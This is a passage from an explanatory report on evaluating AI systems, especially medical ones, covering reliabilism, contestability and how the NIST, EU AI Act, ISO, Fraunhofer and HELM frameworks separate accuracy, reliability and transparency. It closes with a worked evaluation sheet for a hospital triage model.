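Evidence of reliability comes from the past, but a hospital wants to know how a model will perform on its next patients. Grote argues that this weakens London's comparison with drugs. Researchers often expect the results of a drug trial to carry over to other hospitals if the trial included the relevant groups of patients, but an AI model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand poor lighting made many images impossible to grade.

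Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best diagnoses. This disagreement does not prove that the system was wrong, but it means that those doctors could not rely on its American record. If reliability is local, a doctor at a new hospital lacks good grounds for believing a model's outputs until someone has tested it there.

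Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, offer a more detailed answer on the reliabilist side. They study the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that collects data faster than astronomers can analyse it. The image of a black hole that the project published in 2024, for instance, used data from 2018. Machine learning could speed up the work, and Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust opaque methods under certain conditions:

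- The training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers must keep track of the biases that their choices could introduce.
- For familiar kinds of observation, they must first test the method where other methods have already provided answers.
- For new kinds of observation, the results must agree with those of independent methods.

In one case from cosmology, researchers trained a model to estimate the amount of matter in a simulated universe from the properties of a single galaxy. Its estimates were accurate to about 10%, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. Testing was enough to reveal the failure, but the model was opaque, so the researchers could not easily tell what it had learned.

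Agreement between methods is valuable only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two methods each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right in 81 of 82 cases, or 98.8%. If they always make the same errors, they always agree, and their shared answer is only 90% accurate.

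Doboszewski and Elder apply this to PRIMO, a method that fills in detail learned from simulated black holes to produce a sharper image than the telescope's resolution allows. They don't regard the extra detail as reliable, since no other method can check it. They also point out that PRIMO's simulations assume a black hole mass drawn partly from earlier analysis of the same data, so its agreement with earlier images is less impressive.

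Hospitals can independently check the reliability of some models but not others. They can compare a model's readings of scans with radiologists' readings or later biopsy results. For a model that predicts who will fall ill, comparing predictions with what happens to patients is a fair check only if treatment does not change the outcome, and in the pneumonia case it did.

### Whether the indicators bring transparency back in

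Computational reliabilists say that their theory does not require transparency. Durán and Jongsma argue for avoiding it because using a second algorithm to explain the first only moves the problem of opacity to the second. If the second algorithm produces a heatmap, for example, people have no grounds for believing the heatmap unless they know how that algorithm works.

If people can trust an opaque diagnostic model because tests show that it is usually right, they can trust an opaque explanation method because tests show that it is usually faithful. The objection that explanation methods are themselves opaque is therefore weaker than it seems, particularly for a reliabilist. The problem with many heatmaps is that they do badly in such tests. The objection also doesn't apply to a short decision tree, which people can read without a second algorithm.

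Later in the same paper, Durán and Jongsma list transparency as an additional indicator of reliability and call it "necessary, although not sufficient". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reliabilism can do without it. They say the relation between the two needs more work.

A reliabilist can consistently reject a general requirement for interpretability, but still needs a good deal of disclosure. Durán's reliability indicators include how developers collected their data, why they chose a particular design, which experts took part, and what went wrong in earlier versions. Outsiders can't assess any of these unless the developer discloses them. They also can't judge whether two methods are independent without knowing what data and assumptions the methods share. None of this requires anyone to follow the model's calculations.

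Interpretability can also be useful evidence. Durán concedes in a footnote that explanation methods might show whether a face classifier was ignoring the scientifically relevant features of a picture. Someone with only test results would have to guess which other features to vary.

### From accurate outputs to better care

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, object that a more accurate model does not necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors decide what to do with its outputs and may reject good advice they do not understand. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that people often stop following an algorithm after seeing it make even small mistakes. This is most common among experts in the relevant field and when people perceive the algorithm as opaque.

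Suppose doctors are 80% accurate on their own. If they had an opaque model that was 95% accurate but followed it in only half of cases, chosen at random, their overall accuracy would be 87.5%. If they had an interpretable model that was only 90% accurate but followed it in nine cases out of ten, it would be 89%. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that always putting accuracy first can be a lethal prejudice too, but they accept that opaque models could greatly benefit medicine.

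The figures in this example are invented, and the argument depends on whether interpretability changes how people use a model. The earlier experiments with apartment prices and heatmaps for clinicians give the argument little support. Durán and Jongsma also point out that doctors use MRI scanners that they cannot fully explain.

London's standard already allows for this objection. If doctors ignore an opaque model, a trial that measures patients' health will show little benefit from it. The disagreement is then largely about what such trials would show, and Hatherley and colleagues are right that there is little evidence so far that even the most accurate systems benefit patients.

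Grote instead takes the shortage of evidence as a reason to build models around medically relevant features. He argues that such a model may do slightly worse on a benchmark but perform more consistently across hospitals. He doubts that very simple models such as decision trees can replace deep learning for medical images, so he favours combining neural networks with interpretable parts.

Grote's main example is a 2021 model by Alina Jade Barnett and colleagues that assesses lesions on mammograms. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images, and the model learned to compare new lesions with typical examples. Training penalized it for using irrelevant parts of the image. The model's AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. Grote considers this close, though the model would order about 16 in every 100 pairs of lesions wrongly, compared with nine for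 radiologists. He acknowledges that nobody has shown how the model compares with an unrestricted neural network, or whether it reduces doctors' errors.

The steadier performance that Grote hopes for is itself a form of reliability. A model's simplicity may be a reason to expect it to work elsewhere, but hospitals would still have to test whether it does.

### Reasons for the person affected

Even excellent reasons to believe an output do not settle what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never develop the infection. Both groups believe the algorithm and are trying to put safety first.

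A patient's priorities can differ from those of the people who designed the system. An algorithm might rank treatments by how long patients live, while a particular patient cares more about avoiding suffering. Durán and Jongsma recommend that the system offer several treatments and that doctors discuss the risks with the patient. The patient needs to hear the reasons for and against each treatment, which are different from an explanation of how the algorithm works.

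Someone who receives an unfavourable decision may also want to challenge it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked, reviewed or corrected. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error. They distinguish contestability from justifying the use of a model in general, which is a job for experts with test results, and from recourse, which tells people what to change to get a better decision next time. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, refers explicitly to a right to contest automated decisions.

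A high accuracy score does not remove the need for transparency. If a bank's model is 95% accurate and assesses 10,000 applications, it makes 500 mistakes. The bank could truthfully tell those 500 applicants that its model is reliable, but they would learn nothing about their own cases.

Huang and Grote describe a man called Yaojun, whom a 95% accurate model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The pattern is sensible in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. If he learns that his diet determined the prediction, he can accept the model's overall accuracy and still argue that he is likely to be among the 5% of cases it gets wrong.

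People may have grounds to object even when a prediction is accurate. Suppose a company used to discriminate by race, and a model predicts very accurately whom it would have hired then. A rejected applicant who learns that a white applicant with the same record would have got an interview has good reason to demand a review. The model's accuracy doesn't justify the rejection, because the model is reproducing the company's discrimination.

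The statement "if you had been white, you would have got an interview" is a counterfactual explanation. A company can produce one by changing an input and running the model again, so contestability does not require an interpretable model. But many such statements can be true of the same decision. The company might tell the applicant only that another year of experience would have been enough, which is useful for recourse but conceals the discrimination. The number of runs needed to check every combination of suspect features grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features that each have one alternative value require 1,023 runs.

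Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to put their own questions to the model. People could ask only a limited number of questions, because too many answers could reveal private data or let someone copy the model. Case workers would help people choose what to ask. Someone with medical knowledge, for example, could suggest that Yaojun ask how his diet and his illness affected the prediction.

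Sometimes a person doesn't need an explanation of the model. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She might discover the error from a counterfactual explanation if she happened to receive the right one, but it would be much simpler for the bank to show her its figures and ask whether they are correct.

Critics reply that such rights are expensive and hold algorithms to a higher standard than human officials. People who understand a model may also manipulate it, and those who are already privileged are usually best placed to do so. Huang and Grote take these drawbacks seriously and leave open how much of them a society should accept. The answer may reasonably differ between settings, as it did for the citizens' juries, who wanted explanations more for job applications than for kidney transplants. A patient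 can usually question a prediction by talking to the doctor using it, but an applicant rejected by a fully automated system can't do this unless the company provides someone to ask.

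## How evaluation frameworks should score each property

If an evaluation framework merges accuracy, reliability and transparency into one score, neither a hospital choosing a model nor a person who wants to challenge a decision can find what they need in it. The hospital needs evidence that the model works, while the person needs information about their own case.

### How five frameworks divide the properties

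NIST's framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It groups accuracy and robustness under "valid and reliable" and lists transparency and explainability separately.

The EU's AI Act deals with the properties in separate articles for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or score borrowers. Article 13 covers transparency, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

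ISO/IEC 25059 is an international standard that lists the qualities of a good AI system. Its 2023 edition puts correct results under "functional suitability", robustness under "reliability" and transparency under "usability". This arrangement may change, because the standards bodies are working on it again, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The data sheet also lists separate ISO standards on transparency, explainability, the robustness of neural networks and performance measurement.

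*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a catalogue for developers and auditors, written by researchers at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German institute. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions, which include transparency and reliability but not accuracy. Each dimension has several "risk areas". Those for transparency include what users and affected people can know, what experts can know, and whether auditors can check the system. Those for reliability include performance in standard cases, robustness, catching errors and estimating uncertainty.

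HELM is a benchmark for language models that Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2022. It reports accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It does not score a model's transparency, although its researchers publish their prompts and the models' answers, which makes the test itself transparent.

| Framework | Correct outputs | Steadiness when conditions change | Transparency |
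|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Under "valid and reliable" | Under "valid and reliable" | Two entries of its own |
| EU AI Act | Article 15 | Article 15 | Article 13 |
| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) | Under "functional suitability" | Under "reliability" | Under "usability" |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Under "reliability" | Under "reliability" | A dimension of its own |
| HELM | Accuracy | Robustness | Not scored |

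None of the five frameworks treats accuracy as a measure of transparency. They disagree more about how accuracy relates to reliability. An evaluator who follows NIST or the Fraunhofer catalogue could give a system a good overall reliability mark because it is usually right in standard cases, even if its results change when a user rephrases a request. The evaluator can avoid this by reporting each risk area separately.

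Frameworks can also use the same word for different calculations. Rabanser and colleagues' formula compares only totals, so an agent can get a perfect score for robustness even when rephrasing reverses every result. HELM instead takes the worst result for each question across its original and altered versions, so the same agent would score zero. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also publishes the formula.

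### What EU law requires, and from when

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer (the organization using it) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider, usually the developer, must supply instructions that state the system's level of accuracy. Article 15 requires the system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life.

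An accuracy figure is therefore relevant to both articles, but for different reasons. Suppose a provider truthfully states that its model detects 60% of strokes. The hospital has the information that Article 13 requires, but 60% may be too low for Article 15. Another provider's model might detect 95%, which could satisfy Article 15, but the provider would breach Article 13 if it didn't disclose that figure. Both duties apply, so meeting one doesn't excuse a provider from the other.

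The European Commission's *AI Act* page says the law is needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) identifies two purposes for explainability in the draft Act. It should enable people to use a system correctly and overrule it when necessary, and it should help providers and authorities check that the system complies with the law. A nurse using a system and an inspector checking it would need different information, so a single transparency score could not show that both had enough.

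The Act does not specify what percentage is "appropriate". Much of the detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, and a system built to those standards is presumed to comply. The European Commission requested separate standards for transparency, accuracy and robustness, among other areas, according to its *General FAQ*.

Most of these standards have not been published yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a plan to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. By October 2026, the bodies had published one, on how providers manage quality. The standard on logging is still a draft, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*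 gives its publication date as 30 May 2027.

The delay is one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release describes the amendments as simplifications that keep the law's main provisions. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

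The planned standards have moved towards treating the properties separately. An earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité shows a two-part plan that grouped transparency with logging and human oversight, and accuracy with robustness. There are now five parts. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists transparency as Part 2 and accuracy as Part 4. Robustness is Part 5, a project that began on 4 August 2026 according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry.

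The change has caused some confusion. DIN, the German standards body, still lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary of a standard on transparency. A non-binding guide to robustness from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also directs readers to Part 2, which is now the wrong document. The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request for more openness about how the standards are made.

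Separate documents also need to be specific. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. An evaluator has to state which aspect of performance should stay stable, what disturbance it should withstand, and where the system will operate. "The model is robust" could mean that its accuracy survives blurred images, or that its stated confidence survives a move to another hospital. The planned standards aim to cover every sector and do not yet offer this level of detail. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, see a related gap between the Act's legal terms and those used by machine-learning researchers.

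Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) argue in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* that researchers tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm and an end in itself, whereas European law treats it as a means to other ends, such as accountability. They also found that the draft EU AI Act gave little guidance on how to certify that an algorithm is transparent.

If transparency is only a means, an evaluator can sometimes score the results it is meant to produce instead. For example, if explanations are supposed to help nurses catch mistakes, a hospital can count the mistakes they catch. But counting correct outputs cannot measure accountability, which Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish from trustworthiness. People have good reason to accept a trustworthy system's output as correct, while an accountable system lets them assign blame when the output is wrong.

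### Performance measures listed as transparency metrics

A framework can list the properties separately but still use metrics that mix them up. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 63 publications to find out how evaluators score the EU's seven principles for trustworthy AI. It found many established metrics for fairness but little research on scoring transparency.

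McCormack and Bendechache exclude accuracy and reliability from their discussion of transparency. They accept that these are correlated with explainability, but point out that they "do not evaluate or score the transparency itself". They divide transparency into three parts:

- **Data transparency:** whether people can trace and explain how the developer collected and processed the data.
- **Model transparency:** whether they can trace and explain how the developer chose and built the model, and how it works.
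- **Outcome transparency:** whether they can trace, explain and challenge the system's decisions.

Yet one of the two metrics they list for data transparency is a data-accuracy rate, the share of a dataset that is correct. Suppose 9,500 of a hospital's 10,000 patient records are correct, a rate of 95%. If staff correct another 300 without announcing it, the rate rises to 98%, although nobody outside the hospital has learned anything. If the hospital instead publishes the original rate and explains where the errors are, outsiders learn a great deal, but the rate stays at 95%. The metric therefore measures data quality rather than transparency.

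The other metric, data diversity, compares the number of data sources with their size and the dataset used. It has the same problem, because a developer can use twenty sources without naming any of them.

Two of the review's suggestions for outcome transparency are also doubtful. One is to check whether the developer provides a common explanation tool such as LIME, which shows that explanations exist but not that they are faithful. The other is to ask users how much they trust the system. McCormack and Bendechache acknowledge that many other things affect trust, and in the experiments described earlier, people often trusted explanations that did not help them.

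The 2022 meta-survey by Löfström and colleagues shows a similar overlap. Across fifteen surveys, the two most common criteria of explanation quality were the model's performance and appropriate trust, which is much the same as appropriate reliance. Löfström and colleagues include performance because, they argue, the quality of an explanation is closely connected to the quality of the model behind it. This makes some sense, because a perfect explanation of a useless model is not much help to a doctor.

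Averaging a model's accuracy with scores for its explanations produces misleading results. Suppose an evaluator gives a system 0.60 each for faithfulness, user satisfaction and appropriate trust, and 0.70 for accuracy. The average is 0.625. If the developer then installs a model with an accuracy of 0.94 and the other three scores don't change, the average rises to 0.685, so the explanations appear to have improved when only the predictions have. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting Löfström and colleagues' three groups of criteria (model, explanation and user) separately.

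Drawing on philosophy, Sovrano and colleagues similarly argue that truth and explainability are complementary but different, because good explanations can be wrong and correct information can explain very little. They therefore leave truth out of their criteria for measuring explainability.

Evaluators can check any proposed transparency metric by imagining two changes. In the first, the model's outputs become more accurate, but its documents, explanations and readability stay the same. In the second, the developer publishes more or explains the model better, but the outputs stay the same. The score should change only in the second case. The data-accuracy rate fails this check, as does any score for explanations that includes the model's performance. A count of disclosed facts passes, and so does a test in which staff predict the model's outputs, provided they don't succeed merely by knowing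 the right answers.

### Averages, minimum thresholds and separate profiles

An evaluator who has a sound measure of each property still has to decide whether to combine them. The evaluator might, for example, score two systems from 0 to 1 on each property. The transparency score is the share of twenty necessary facts that the developer discloses.

| | Accuracy | Reliability | Transparency | Average |
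|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| System B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Systems A and B have the same average score, but in 1,000 cases System A makes 50 errors and System B makes 300. System A's developer discloses five of the twenty facts, while System B's discloses fourteen. A buyer who saw only the averages would have no reason to prefer either system.

Weights would break the tie, but the winner depends on who chooses them. If accuracy counts for 50%, reliability for 30% and transparency for 20%, System A scores 0.795 and System B still scores 0.70. Swapping the weights for accuracy and transparency lowers System A's score to 0.585, and it loses to System B.

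Evaluators also choose the scales. If 90% of the cases have the same answer, a model that always gives that answer has an accuracy of 0.90. An evaluator could reasonably score System A on its improvement over this baseline instead, which is (0.95 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 0.50. System A's average would then fall from 0.70 to 0.55, although the system hadn't changed.

Multiplying the scores penalizes a single bad result more heavily. The geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores, is about 0.60 for System A and 0.70 for System B. But a system with excellent transparency and an accuracy of 0.25 would also score 0.60, so readers still could not tell which property was poor.

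Averages help a buyer who has fifty products to compare and can't study fifty full reports, or a regulator who wants one figure to follow from year to year. Averaging also reduces noise when several tests measure the same thing, such as accuracy under five different rewordings of the same tasks. Averaging is much harder to defend when the numbers measure different things and one cannot make up for another. Good documentation, for example, does not help a patient whom the model misdiagnoses. Gyevnar and colleagues cite Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's warning about a similar trade-off in law, where poor automated decisions become acceptable as long as the people affected receive some kind of explanation.

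Minimum thresholds prevent a high score on one property from offsetting a low score on another. If a hospital requires at least 0.90 for accuracy, 0.85 for reliability and 0.60 for transparency, both systems fail. System A fails only on transparency, so its developer knows what to improve and might fix it within weeks by publishing more.

However, someone has to justify the thresholds, and Löfström and colleagues found no accepted ones for explanations. Sampling error also makes it harder to tell whether a model meets a threshold. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 90% will score below 90% in about half of all tests. To be reasonably confident that the true figure is above 90%, an evaluator with 1,000 cases would need a score of nearly 92%.

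When a framework sets many thresholds, good systems can fail by chance. If a good system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about four in ten such systems would fail at least one test. Thresholds also give developers little reason to improve their systems once they have passed.

A profile reports every score separately, without a total, so different readers can use different parts of it. In the transparency index, for example, the scores for groups of indicators were more informative than the total. HELM also reports its results this way, with a separate ranking for each property. However, a profile doesn't determine a decision, so two committees can read the same one and make opposite choices. A company can also advertise its best score and leave out the rest.

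The methods work best in combination. Evaluators can average repeated measurements of one property, publish the properties as a profile, and set minimums for the few failures that would rule a system out. They should choose those minimums before they see the results, or a buyer who already likes a system can lower any minimum it fails. The Fraunhofer procedure follows a similar order, in which assessors work out how much protection the use requires, judge each risk area, summarize each dimension, and finally consider the system as a whole.

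### An evaluation sheet for a hospital triage model

Suppose a company offers a hospital a model that uses a patient's age, vital signs and main complaint on arrival to estimate the risk that the patient will need intensive care within a day. The model flags high-risk patients, and a nurse then decides whom the doctors should see first. An evaluation sheet for the model could have seven rows, because reliability and transparency each need more than one test.

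| Property | What the evaluator measures | Test | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model's flags against what happened to the patients | Run the model on past patients who were not in its training data | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Reliability: robustness | The model's flags on altered records | Remove the blood pressure reading, or change the temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit | Sensitivity on altered records ÷ sensitivity on the originals |
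| Reliability: calibration | The model's stated risks against what happened | Group patients by stated risk and count how many needed intensive care | Gap in percentage points |
| Disclosure | The company's documents | Compare them with a list of facts that the hospital needs | Each fact marked present or absent |
| Interpretability | How well staff can follow the model's workings | Show staff how the model works, then have them predict its flags for new patients | Share predicted correctly, next to the share from guessing |
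| Explanation: faithfulness | The explanations against the model | Change the feature that an explanation names, then change a different one | Difference in the effect on the stated risk |
| Explanation: use by staff | Nurses' decisions with and without explanations | Give nurses a mixture of right and wrong flags | Share of right flags accepted and share of wrong flags corrected |

Each row also needs the name of someone who can check the result, and a failure that the test would miss:

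| Property | Who can check it | A failure it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The hospital, from its own records | A pattern that holds only because of how doctors treated past patients |
| Reliability: robustness | Anyone who can run the model on altered records | A change that nobody thought of testing |
| Reliability: calibration | The hospital, from its own records | A model that gives every patient the same average risk |
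| Disclosure | Any reader can see whether a fact is there, but only an auditor with access to the company can confirm it | A precise statement that is false |
| Interpretability | An evaluator with access to the model and to staff | A rule that staff understand perfectly but that is medically wrong |
| Explanation: faithfulness | Anyone who can run the model on altered records | A bad model, truthfully explained |
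| Explanation: use by staff | The hospital, with nurses' time | Whether nurses understood the model or just knew the right answer |

In an invented example, the hospital tests the model on 2,000 past patients, of whom 100 needed intensive care. The model flags 92 of these 100 and 285 of the other 1,900. The sheet gives sensitivity (92%) and specificity (85%) instead of overall accuracy, because a model that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate.

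Suppose the hospital has set a minimum sensitivity of 90%. The model seems to pass with 92%, but the test included only 100 critically ill patients, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 97%. If the score stayed the same, the hospital would need about 700 critically ill patients to be reasonably sure that the true figure was above 90%. At the same rate of illness, it would need records for about 14,000 patients. A small hospital could pool its records with other hospitals, or have nurses assess every patient independently until it has enough results.

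The robustness row has to specify the disturbance, as *Lost in Vagueness* recommends. If sensitivity falls from 92% to 69% when the blood pressure reading is missing, the ratio is 0.75. This drop matters much more in a department where staff often take that reading late than in one where they always take it first. A useful test of consistency would compare the model with its next version and count the patients whose flags change. Running the same version repeatedly on identical records would reveal little, because a fixed classifier normally gives the same output every time.

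The interpretability row should include the accuracy a nurse could achieve by guessing. The model flags 377 of the 2,000 patients, so a nurse who always predicted "no flag" would be right 81% of the time. If nurses who have studied the model correctly predict whether it will flag a patient 85% of the time, they have learned very little about it.

One test can catch some problems that another misses. The accuracy test would not reveal a problem like the one with asthma in the pneumonia study. But the hospital can include how patients in the training data were treated in its list of necessary facts, and a faithful explanation might show that asthma lowers the stated risk. A doctor who saw either would have a reason to investigate. The tests could all still miss some failures, such as a shortcut that works in all the available data and doesn't appear in the explanations.

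Only some rows need a minimum. The hospital should set one for sensitivity, because a missed patient may die, and should require the facts it needs to interpret the accuracy figures. It has less reason to require that nurses can predict the model's flags, since they can examine the patient and overrule the model. How often they correct its wrong flags is more important. A bank that refuses loans automatically would set different minimums, since its applicants may need grounds for an appeal.

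A completed sheet applies only to the version of the model that the hospital tested. The EU's draft standard on logging addresses this problem by requiring, in its definition of traceability, logs that let an authority or provider check that a system was running as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. Logs can also record changes in the accuracy of the model's predictions, so the hospital would know when to repeat the tests.
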